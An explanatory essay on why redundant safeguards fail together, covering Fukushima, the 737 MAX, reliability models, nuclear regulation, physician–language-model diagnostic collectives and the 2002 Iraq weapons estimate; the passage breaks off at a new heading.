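The emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shared a location. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the available diesel generators started as intended. About fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded the site. Only one of the plant's thirteen generators remained usable, and three reactors melted down.

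Most of the generators stood in basements and needed seawater for cooling. Three were air-cooled, and two of these stood at ground level in a separate building, where the water did not submerge them. They failed anyway because the water flooded the switchgear that connected them to the plant, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident. The plant's designers had therefore varied the cooling and position of some generators, but not everything the generators needed to deliver power. The third air-cooled generator, at reactor 6, kept working and supplied reactors 5 and 6, which operators shut down safely.

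On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS lowered the aircraft's nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

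The other sensor was working both times but nothing compared the two, so these were not common-cause failures. Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The pilots were in effect the second channel, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. The company later changed the software to compare both sensors and keep MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but this matters little for a function that can safely stay off.

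The three cases call for different remedies. Comparing readings from two identical sensors would probably have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. A third copy of Ariane's inertial unit would have failed with the other two wherever engineers had put it. At Fukushima, another generator of the same design, placed on a hill with its own switchgear, could have kept the cooling running.

### The beta-factor model

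Engineers often estimate the effect of common causes with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed at the reactor company General Atomic in the 1970s. Suppose each of two identical units fails with probability q when the plant needs it. A fraction b of these failures comes from causes that strike both units, and the rest occur independently. The probability that both units fail is then roughly

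b·q + ((1−b)·q)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes both units fail, and the second is the chance that they fail separately. If q = 0.001 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. Shared causes produce a tenth of each unit's failures but more than 99% of the joint failures. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the one in a million we would expect from independent units.

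When failures are this rare, b is almost equal to the error correlation r between the two units. The result also matches the earlier example in which programs failed on 10% of occasions on a few hard inputs, although the cause there was unequal difficulty rather than a shared event. The model makes it easy to compare possible improvements:

| Units | q | b | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
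| 2 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100.8 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10.0 |

Adding a third copy makes almost no difference, whereas reducing b, the share of a unit's failures that also affect the other units, from 10% to 1% prevents nearly nine-tenths of joint failures. Making each unit ten times as reliable would work as well if b stayed the same. But better manufacturing may remove mostly independent defects, which would raise b and hardly change the number of joint failures.

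Engineers estimate b from records of how similar equipment has failed. This is reasonable for frequent causes, such as poor maintenance, but the records contain little about a tsunami that comes once in several centuries. The estimate is also an average over causes, and b can differ greatly from one cause to another. For Ariane's faulty conversion, b was effectively 1, since any unit with that software would fail on that trajectory.

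### Keeping backups apart

Placing backup units far apart protects them against fires, floods and flying debris. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, whose lines ran close together in the tail. Units can also affect each other through their wiring. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, think it is not unreasonable to assume that physical hardware faults occur independently if the units have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. US nuclear regulations (eCFR) similarly define an alternate power source as one with minimum potential to fail together with the plant's other supplies.

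Maintenance can undo this separation. In 1983, mechanics replaced the same oil-system part on all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet and left out the seals each time, so all three engines lost oil. The pilots shut one down, the other two stopped, and they landed only because they restarted the first. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft far from airports now try to avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during the same maintenance visit.

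A backup protects against a design fault only if it is designed differently from the main system, however far apart the two are. It can use another manufacturer's hardware, different software or another physical principle. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems, each of which triggers its own shutdown mechanism. One mechanism drops rods into the reactor, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Either computer system can stop the reactor alone, so no voting mechanism has to decide between them, but either can also stop it unnecessarily.

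Bishop argues that having two shutdown mechanisms with different functions may be worth more than having separately written software, because several programs can all conform to the same mistaken requirement. If the first mechanism's specification is wrong, the second can still protect the plant. Nuclear plants also use defence in depth, in which further layers limit the harm when earlier ones fail. If neither shutdown mechanism works, a concrete containment building may still hold back the radioactive material.

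### Flight controls at Airbus and Boeing

A reactor can usually shut down if its safety computers disagree, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Bishop describes how Airbus therefore arranges different computers in self-checking pairs. One computer in each pair calculates the command and the other monitors it. If their results differ by more than a set tolerance, the pair shuts down and another pair takes over with a different mix of software.

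Five flight-control computers control the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988. Thomson-CSF built two of them with Motorola processors, and SFENA built the other three with Intel processors. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, and Airbus required different software for each channel. Computers of the same type run the same software, so the aircraft carries four different programs. One design fault could therefore disable all the computers of one type and leave the other type working. If all five fail, the pilots still have mechanical control of the rudder and the tailplane, which is enough to keep the aircraft stable while they try to restore the computers.

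The Boeing 777, in service since 1995, has three primary flight computers. Each contains three processing channels, with processors from AMD, Intel and Motorola. All nine channels run software from the same source code, though Boeing used a different compiler (the program that translates source code into processor instructions) for each type of processor. Using different processors can expose a hardware fault like the one found in Intel's Pentium chip in 1994, which gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Comparing the channels would not expose a mistake in the source code, because all nine share it.

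Boeing originally planned to have three teams write the software separately, but the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence lost. It decided to spend the effort on one well-tested program instead. This problem is common. In a NASA experiment that Bishop reviews, the teams asked an average of 150 questions each. Answering such questions helps remove ambiguities, but a mistake in an answer sent to every team can lead them all to make the same error.

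The 777 therefore relies on simpler equipment to protect against a shared software fault. Analogue electronics can pass the pilots' commands to the control surfaces without the primary computers, and cables connect the controls to the stabiliser and two of the wing spoilers. This backup offers fewer automatic protections, but it has less software that could fail and uses none of the primary computers' source code. Accidents are too rare to show whether Airbus or Boeing made the better choice.

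### Why testing cannot settle it

Aviation regulators generally want a catastrophic failure to be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a figure by running the equipment and waiting for failures. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight will run for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average. Waiting for three failures, which would make the test reasonably informative, would take 342 years.

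The failure rates of redundant parts can be multiplied only after someone has established that the parts fail independently. If three versions of a program run once per second, each fails once in a million runs, and a majority vote decides the output, then independent failures would give the system about a one in 100 million chance of failing in any hour. Without the assumption of independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

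Checking whether the versions fail independently requires observing how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, a pair would fail together once in ten billion hours. If the pair instead failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. Engineers would then probably conclude that the versions were independent.

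Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence, but they cannot confirm it for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue that even the assumption that electrically isolated processors break down independently is unprovable and untestable, though physical laws make it reasonable. They do not consider independence a reasonable assumption for design faults, which come from human reasoning.

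The argument concerns the use of statistical testing to establish extreme reliability. If one failure in a thousand is acceptable, by contrast, 3,000 representative trials without a failure justify about 95% confidence that the system is good enough. The argument also leaves room for other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Butler and Finelli think that at extreme levels of reliability, the choice between such methods has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

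### The US policy for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks applicants to assume that a digital system suffers a common-cause failure and to work out what would happen next, rather than asking for a test that proves independence. It adopted this policy in 1993, when digital controls were replacing analogue ones. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), NRC staff asked the commissioners for more flexibility, including the option of having no diverse automatic backup. The Commission approved the request with edits in May 2023.

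Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, sets out the current version, which has four points:

1. The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in as much detail as the risk warrants, and show that it has identified and addressed the vulnerabilities.
2. It must analyse each postulated common-cause failure with realistic calculations of how the plant would respond, with an approach based on estimated risk, or with both.
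3. It must show that the failure is reasonably preventable, that the plant can limit the consequences, or that the risk is not significant. If the risk is significant and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate, it must provide a diverse backup.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that are independent of the digital system and unlikely to fail with it, unless the applicant proposes another approach and the design is comparably safe.

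The diverse backup can be automatic or manual, as long as it acts in time, and it can perform a different function from the system it backs up. It does not have to be classified as safety equipment if its quality is good enough. The applicant has to document why whatever disables the main system is unlikely to disable the backup too. Other acceptable measures could include the development practices and hardware architectures that EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, recommends for preventing software faults or limiting their spread.

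The NRC still treats common-cause failure as a central concern, but it is making digital upgrades easier. Its *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed an explicit rule that safety system designs must address common-cause failures. In November 2026 the NRC published draft guidance for comment that would remove wording that seemed to stop plants from replacing reactor protection systems without prior approval, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that a broader proposal from July 2026 would let plants use risk calculations when deciding whether a change needs approval.

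The move towards risk estimates has a weakness that follows from Butler and Finelli's argument. A risk calculation for a digital protection system needs the probability that its software disables every copy at once, which nobody can measure if it is very low. The policy partly compensates by requiring applicants who use risk estimates to consider defence in depth as well. The manual controls in point 4 also help, since operators can use them even if the estimate was far too optimistic.

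### When redundancy does harm

Some critics think that redundancy can make a system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether more guards would make nuclear facilities more secure. Each additional guard might stop an intruder but might also be a thief. If each guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a thief, a facility with fifty guards has about a 5% chance of employing at least one. Added safety equipment can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, melting some of the fuel.

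Sagan's other two objections concern people. Guards may be less watchful if they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder, and an organisation that trusts its backups may take greater risks. The space shuttle Challenger is an example of the second problem. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, and the second one made managers more willing to tolerate damage to the first. Both seals in one joint failed on the cold morning of the launch in 1986. In the Ariane case, the Inquiry Board blamed incomplete analysis and did not report that anyone had relied on somebody else to do the work, although the many reviews make it look as if responsibility was diffuse.

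The sociologist John Downer argues in *When Failure Is an Option* (2009) that redundancy lets regulators calculate levels of reliability that no test could demonstrate, and that these calculations depend on doubtful assumptions about independence. He also points out that the mechanism that detects a failure and brings in the backup can fail too. A Malaysia Airlines 777 had such a failure in 2005. One of the accelerometers in its navigation unit had broken four years earlier, and the unit had carried on with the others, as designed. When a second accelerometer broke, a software fault caused the unit to use the first one again. The aircraft pitched up and climbed by itself, with simultaneous warnings that it was flying too fast and too slowly, before the crew regained control.

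Engineers who favour redundancy can accept much of this. Bishop, writing before either critique, agreed that nobody can assume independence and that diversity is no substitute for careful quality control. But he pointed out that people who would not trust their lives to three different programs would have to trust them to one. Suppose, pessimistically, that all faulty versions share the same fault. If each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, a majority vote among three is no safer than a single program. At 90% the vote is about three times safer, and at 99% about thirty times. These figures assume that each version's chance of having a fault is independent of the others, but they illustrate why he thought redundancy worked best with programs that were already good.

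The objection about complexity is strongest against backups that need elaborate software to coordinate them, and weaker against CANDU's separate shutdown systems or the 777's cables. Overconfidence is harder to prevent through design, because a backup that works well gives people good reasons to trust it. Downer agrees that airliners are extremely safe. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he attributes this mainly to decades of flying similar designs and learning from their accidents, rather than to the calculations made before they flew. A new type of reactor has no comparable record, and its operators cannot accept the accidents it would take to build one in the same way.

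## Physicians and language models diagnosing the same cases

Physicians train for years with patients, while language models learn medicine mostly from text, and far more of it than anyone could read. If this leads them to make different mistakes, a physician and a model might check each other better than two physicians or two models could. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 2,133 written cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, and found that mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone.

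### Pooling physicians' judgements

Earlier studies had shown that several physicians can do better than one even when they don't talk to each other. In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues simulated groups of doctors diagnosing breast and skin cancer. Combining the doctors' separate judgements gave better results than relying on the best doctor in the group, but only if the doctors were about equally accurate.

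For example, if three doctors answer a yes-or-no question, make independent errors, and are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If instead one is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, and the group would do better to follow its best member. The two weaker doctors wrongly overrule the best one in 14% of cases and correct that doctor in only 4%.

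Most diagnoses are open-ended rather than yes-or-no questions. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) studied open-ended diagnosis with data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on teaching cases. Each of the 2,069 users gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses, known as a differential diagnosis, for one or more of 1,572 cases. A list counted as correct if the right answer was among its top three. Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time, groups of two 75%, and groups of nine 85.6%.

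Some of this improvement could come from groups having more guesses, since some users entered only one diagnosis while a group had a full list. But when the researchers took one diagnosis from each person and allowed the group only one answer, groups of nine were still about 20 percentage points more accurate than individuals.

Barnett and colleagues also compared groups with specialists. On 166 cases in their own fields, single specialists were right 66.3% of the time, hardly better than the 63.9% for individuals from other fields. Two nonspecialists together reached 77.7%, so on these cases a second opinion improved accuracy more than specialist training did. This may not be true in a hospital, because part of a specialist's skill is knowing what to look for, and a teaching case already includes the important clues. The study also had only 54 specialists, so it could have missed a moderate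 advantage for them.

People's errors overlap too. *Tool and Trainer* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Simulated committees that voted by majority were right 70.5% of the time, compared with the 75.6% expected if errors were independent. Voting therefore produced about a third of the gain expected from independent errors. Nogueira and colleagues had found that the corresponding share was 43% for groups of three programs written by different AI models.

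In this experiment, participants who diagnosed with AI assistance were more accurate, and their remaining errors were more varied even though they all used the same AI. This is probably because the AI corrected many of the mistakes that participants had in common.

### Turning free text into votes

Zöller and colleagues also used the Human Diagnosis Project, which supplied 40,762 lists of diagnoses from 3,669 physicians, or about 19 lists per case. Most of the physicians were residents, who are still in training, but they were about as accurate as senior doctors. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has had worsening chest pain for two weeks, with a cough, fever and shortness of breath. Her lungs wheeze, and her X-ray is normal. She has recently been around construction in Ohio, which suggests histoplasmosis, a fungal infection people can catch from disturbed soil in that part of the United States.

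The researchers gave the same descriptions to five language models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. They asked each for up to five diagnoses in order of probability. To find a good prompt, they tried telling the model to act as a medical expert, to check each diagnosis against the findings, or to follow five worked examples.

To combine the answers, the researchers had to recognise when two answers meant the same disease. A program first removed differences in spelling, plurals and abbreviations. It then looked for each diagnosis in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that lists synonyms under one code. This matched 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, the program converted each phrase into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning and chose the SNOMED CT term with the most similar numbers. When the researchers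 tried this second method on diagnoses they had already matched, it gave the same code 99.4% of the time.

Each diagnosis then received one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. For example, a physician might list histoplasmosis and then pneumonia, while a model lists bronchitis, histoplasmosis and pneumonia, in that order. With equal weights, histoplasmosis gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 points, bronchitis gets 1, and pneumonia gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83. Histoplasmosis comes first in the combined list even though the model ranked bronchitis first.

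Each member's weight depended on past performance. It started at 1 and, after each training case the member got right, rose by the share of the group that had been wrong. In a group of five, the only member to solve a case would gain 0.8, while a case that all five solved would add nothing. The rule therefore rewards being right when others are wrong, not just being right often. All physicians shared one weight because many had solved too few cases to have their own. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest. Weighting usually helped, but mixed groups generally beat individual physicians and models even with equal weights.

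### Five physicians against five models

The 2024 preprint of the study, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, gives the scores of each model and every combination of models. Together with the published figures for physicians, they show how often the correct diagnosis was among the top five:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnosis in the top five |
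|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 44.8% |
| One physician, on average | 51% |
| Gemini Pro | 55.4% |
| Mistral Large | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 | 62.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.0% |
| All five models | 71.8% |
| Five physicians | 78% |

Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models together outperformed 85% of individual physicians. Yet five physicians together did better than the five models together. We would expect this if the physicians' errors overlapped less than the models'. But physicians could enter just one diagnosis, while the models could use all five places, so pooling may have helped physicians partly by filling their lists.

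Adding any one model to a physician or a group of physicians generally improved the result. Adding the best or second-best model helped more than adding another physician. Adding one physician also improved every model, and even the group of five models. The improvement was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the strongest. These results held in each of the five most common specialties, including cardiology and neurology. They also held for medical students, who could outperform groups of physicians when combined with the models.

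### What each side missed

Physicians and models each named some of the correct diagnoses that the other missed. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. On average, a single physician named it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, and usually put it first. Physicians working alone missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models named it in 31% to 51% of those.

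By these counts, the best model and a physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% we would expect if their errors were independent. This corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3, and the correlation is almost the same for the weakest model. Physicians' and models' errors are therefore far from independent, probably in part because some cases are hard for everyone. Even so, at least one of the two named the correct diagnosis in 76% of cases, so a combined list could include it at most that often. The best model alone named it in 66%.

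Physicians and models share difficult cases, which is easier to see in groups of physicians. Groups of five missed the diagnosis in 22% of cases, and the models found it in 17% to 32% of those, far below their usual rate. The physicians had already solved most of the easier cases, so a model added to the group had mainly hard ones left to solve. Conversely, groups of five physicians named the diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model had missed.

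It also matters whether two judges who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Zöller and colleagues compared the top-ranked diagnoses of physicians and models. Two models agreed more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong. A physician and a model who both missed the diagnosis were thus more likely to disagree than two models were, which would warn anyone comparing their answers of a possible error.

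### How a weaker judge can help

Wrong answers can scatter widely in open-ended diagnosis, since SNOMED CT has more than 83,000 entries for disorders. This weakens the requirement from Condorcet's theorem that voters be right more than half the time. If three judges are each right 40% of the time and err independently, their majority is right only 35% of the time on a yes-or-no question. On an open question where no two wrong answers ever match, any diagnosis that two of them name must be correct. If the group picks an answer at random when all three differ, it is right about 50% of the time overall, more often than any of its members. But if all their wrong answers were the same, the group would again be right only 35% of the time.

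Llama 2 was the weakest of the five models by a wide margin, but adding it to Claude 3 raised the share of cases with the correct diagnosis in the top five from 65.0% to 66.9%. Adding Gemini instead raised it to 69.3%, slightly more than the 68.4% with Mistral, even though Mistral was more accurate than Gemini on its own. Gemini's answers presumably overlapped less with Claude's than Mistral's did, although a difference of under one percentage point could be due to chance.

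The benefit of combining models depends on whether the group produces a list of diagnoses or a single one. In a longer list, a weak model can add a diagnosis without displacing a better one. When only the top-ranked diagnosis counted, adding Llama 2 to Claude left accuracy at 48.7%, and the group of all five models was slightly worse at 48.2%. Several models would therefore be more useful for suggesting possibilities to a physician than for making the final decision.

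The study has other limits. The Human Diagnosis Project chose cases partly for their educational value, which may have excluded very rare conditions and common, straightforward ones. Zöller and colleagues think the improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. They also excluded cases with images and did not study whether better diagnoses led to better treatment. Two of the researchers cofounded the project and have a financial interest in it. The physicians answered alone, which kept them from influencing one another but also from sharing knowledge. The models date from early 2024 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

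### Microsoft's virtual panel

Microsoft's results for a newer system, MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), suggest that one broad model may now outperform physicians by so much that their help matters less. Microsoft presented the results in *Science*, and in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that October. The system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Park's Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), generalist physicians were right on 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

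*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file doesn't include a test they order, this model invents a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

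MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and rejects expensive ones that would add little.
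- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The five roles debate and then agree on the next step. In one case from the *Science* paper, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease and gave a vague explanation involving several causes, according to the Chinese outlet DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

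This shows how a panel of roles can help even though its members all draw on the same knowledge. A model may have learned about scurvy but settle on another explanation too early, and an instruction to look for contradictory evidence can lead it to use what it learned. But the five roles, despite their different tasks, share any gap or false belief in the underlying model. If the model had never learned that stomach surgery can lead to a vitamin deficiency, the Dr. Challenger role would have lacked that fact too.

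We can't infer from the panel's overall accuracy how much its members' errors overlap. Five roles that always made the same mistakes would reach 83% accuracy if each were right 83% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, three independent judges could reach the same figure by majority vote if each were right only about 74% of the time. To distinguish these possibilities, someone would have to record each role's diagnosis before the debate and count how often the roles made the same mistake.

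The 2025 results suggest that most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. OpenAI's o3 alone was right on 78.6% of the cases, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. With the five roles, it reached 79.9% at $2,397. A setting designed for maximum accuracy, which also combined several responses, reached 85.5% at $7,184. The physician Yusuf Yeşil draws the same conclusion about the 2026 version in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026). The system raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, but the models it was compared with had only minimal instructions, so better instructions, rather than cross-checking, might explain some of the gain.

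The grading also relied on a single model. In the 2025 study, o3 judged whether each diagnosis was correct, including diagnoses that o3 had made. It was given the correct answer, which reduces the danger that it would approve its own mistakes. Physicians also regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 human ones. They disagreed with o3 on only five, and in four of these they thought it had been too strict.

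The comparison with physicians has drawn more criticism. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 2025 study tested only 21 generalists and did not let them use textbooks or consult colleagues. The newer study allowed references, which partly answers this objection and raised the physicians' score by 14 points. Park cites another objection, from TechCrunch, that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. If pooling nine physicians added 23 points, as it did for Barnett and colleagues, the group would still reach only 59%. Specialists could do better, especially together, but the gap is large. All of this concerns simulated cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish an effect on patients' outcomes. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients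 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Whether physicians still improve the result

A physician who is less accurate than a model can still catch its mistakes, but how many depends heavily on how correlated their errors are. In Microsoft's comparison, the system was wrong on 17% of cases and physicians were wrong on 64%. If the errors were independent, a physician with that error rate would be right on 36% of the system's mistakes, or about 6% of all cases. If the correlation were 0.3, as it was for the older models, the physician would be right on only about 4% of the system's mistakes, or 0.7% of all cases.

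The physician would also be wrong in many cases that the system got right. At a correlation of 0.3, this would happen in 48% of all cases, nearly seventy times as often as the reverse. Someone who saw the two disagree and knew nothing else should almost always side with the system. This is an extreme form of the condition from Kurvers's study, in which judges who differ greatly in accuracy gain little from an equal vote. Physicians would be more useful if they knew which disagreements to take seriously, for example because they had examined the patient and noticed something missing from the record.

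Zöller and colleagues argue that expert involvement remains crucial because some weaknesses of language models may be inherent. Their data suggest that this involvement could become less valuable as models get stronger, since physicians improved the strongest model the least. Repeating their comparison with current models would test this most directly, but several studies from 2026 offer partial evidence.

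Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI reasoning model on tasks that included real emergency cases. Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, identifies the model as o1-preview, which was already old by then. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that it matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, the model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the symptoms. This result makes it harder to attribute language models' success to tidy written cases. But the model may still make different mistakes from doctors, so the result doesn't settle whether combining the two would do better still.

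*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) examines what happens when physicians use an AI system's suggestions. The suggestions helped most with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where physicians did worst on their own. But physicians sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis, which could have exposed the AI's error, for a wrong one that the AI had suggested.

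Collecting both judgements before either side sees the other's would avoid this. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements improves accuracy, and compares this approach with giving people AI advice. It tests the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each make a decision and a second person is consulted only if they disagree. For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as a majority vote among all three, with less work. If the first person and the AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the second person is needed in only 32% of cases.

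The saving comes from accepting every case in which the first person and the AI agree, so the second person never sees the errors those two share. Shared errors make up 4% of cases in this example, or 8.8% if the error correlation is 0.3.

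## Intelligence agencies and the 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons

Specialists can share an error even when they work for different organisations. In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stocks around the same time.

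The agencies seemed well placed to catch each other's mistakes because the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau each had their own analysts and could add a dissent. Two inquiries reconstructed what happened, one by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (*Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, 2004) and one by the presidential WMD Commission (*Case Study*, 2005).

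An estimate like this normally takes several months, but the agencies had three weeks. Officials assembled the text from existing papers, circulated a draft and spent one day discussing it with analysts. They did not send it to outside experts. One of the officials in charge later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. If so, everyone could have predicted the outsiders' agreement, so it would have been worth little by Barnett's test, and the same is true of the agencies' agreement with one another.

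### A hundred reports from one man

The claim about biological weapons rested mainly on Curveball, the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad. He said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories to hide them from inspectors. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency, but it would not let the Americans question him themselves. Three other people supplied one report each, and the agencies attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". The WMD Commission traced what became of all four:

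| Source | Reports on mobile factories | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | almost 100 | The CIA withdrew them in 2004 as fabricated |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own account in October 2003 |
| A man associated with an Iraqi opposition group | 1 | The Defense Intelligence Agency declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw the report |
| A fourth source | 1 | US agencies could not find out who had supplied the information |

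Curveball's reports all depended on whether he was telling the truth. If we treat them as 100 votes with an error correlation of 0.95, the effective number of votes is about 1.05. Analysts often could not tell that they were counting the same evidence twice, because CIA reports did not show whether several came from the same person. Allied intelligence services also exchanged reports without naming their sources, so two services could seem to confirm each other when both were relying on the same informant.

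Nobody had taken responsibility for checking whether Curveball himself was credible. The Defense Intelligence Agency's staff considered themselves a "conduit" and left that to analysts. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but a well-informed liar's story could be both. A CIA manager who heard in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator thought this was "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. Sagan described the same danger among guards who expect their colleagues to notice an intruder.

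In 2001 two foreign services had already warned that satellite images showed a wall across the path that the mobile factories supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 another service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

In December 2002, after the agencies had issued the estimate, a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that they should not rely on Curveball. She said the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described. A biological weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source, and the analyst seems to have won the argument. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations two months later without hearing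 about these doubts. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons site.

Curveball's story also influenced chemical weapons analysts. One senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. They changed direction because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The inference was reasonable, but it meant that the opinions of both groups of specialists depended on Curveball, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

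The estimate of chemical weapons had another weakness, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls layering. Analysts thought that a certain type of tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological weapons. They inferred from these trucks that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and from the movements that it had resumed production and added to its stockpile. If each of these three inferences had a 70% chance of being right, given the one before, all three would have a 34% chance of being right. The agencies did not account for this accumulated uncertainty when they wrote that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents.

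### The aluminium tubes

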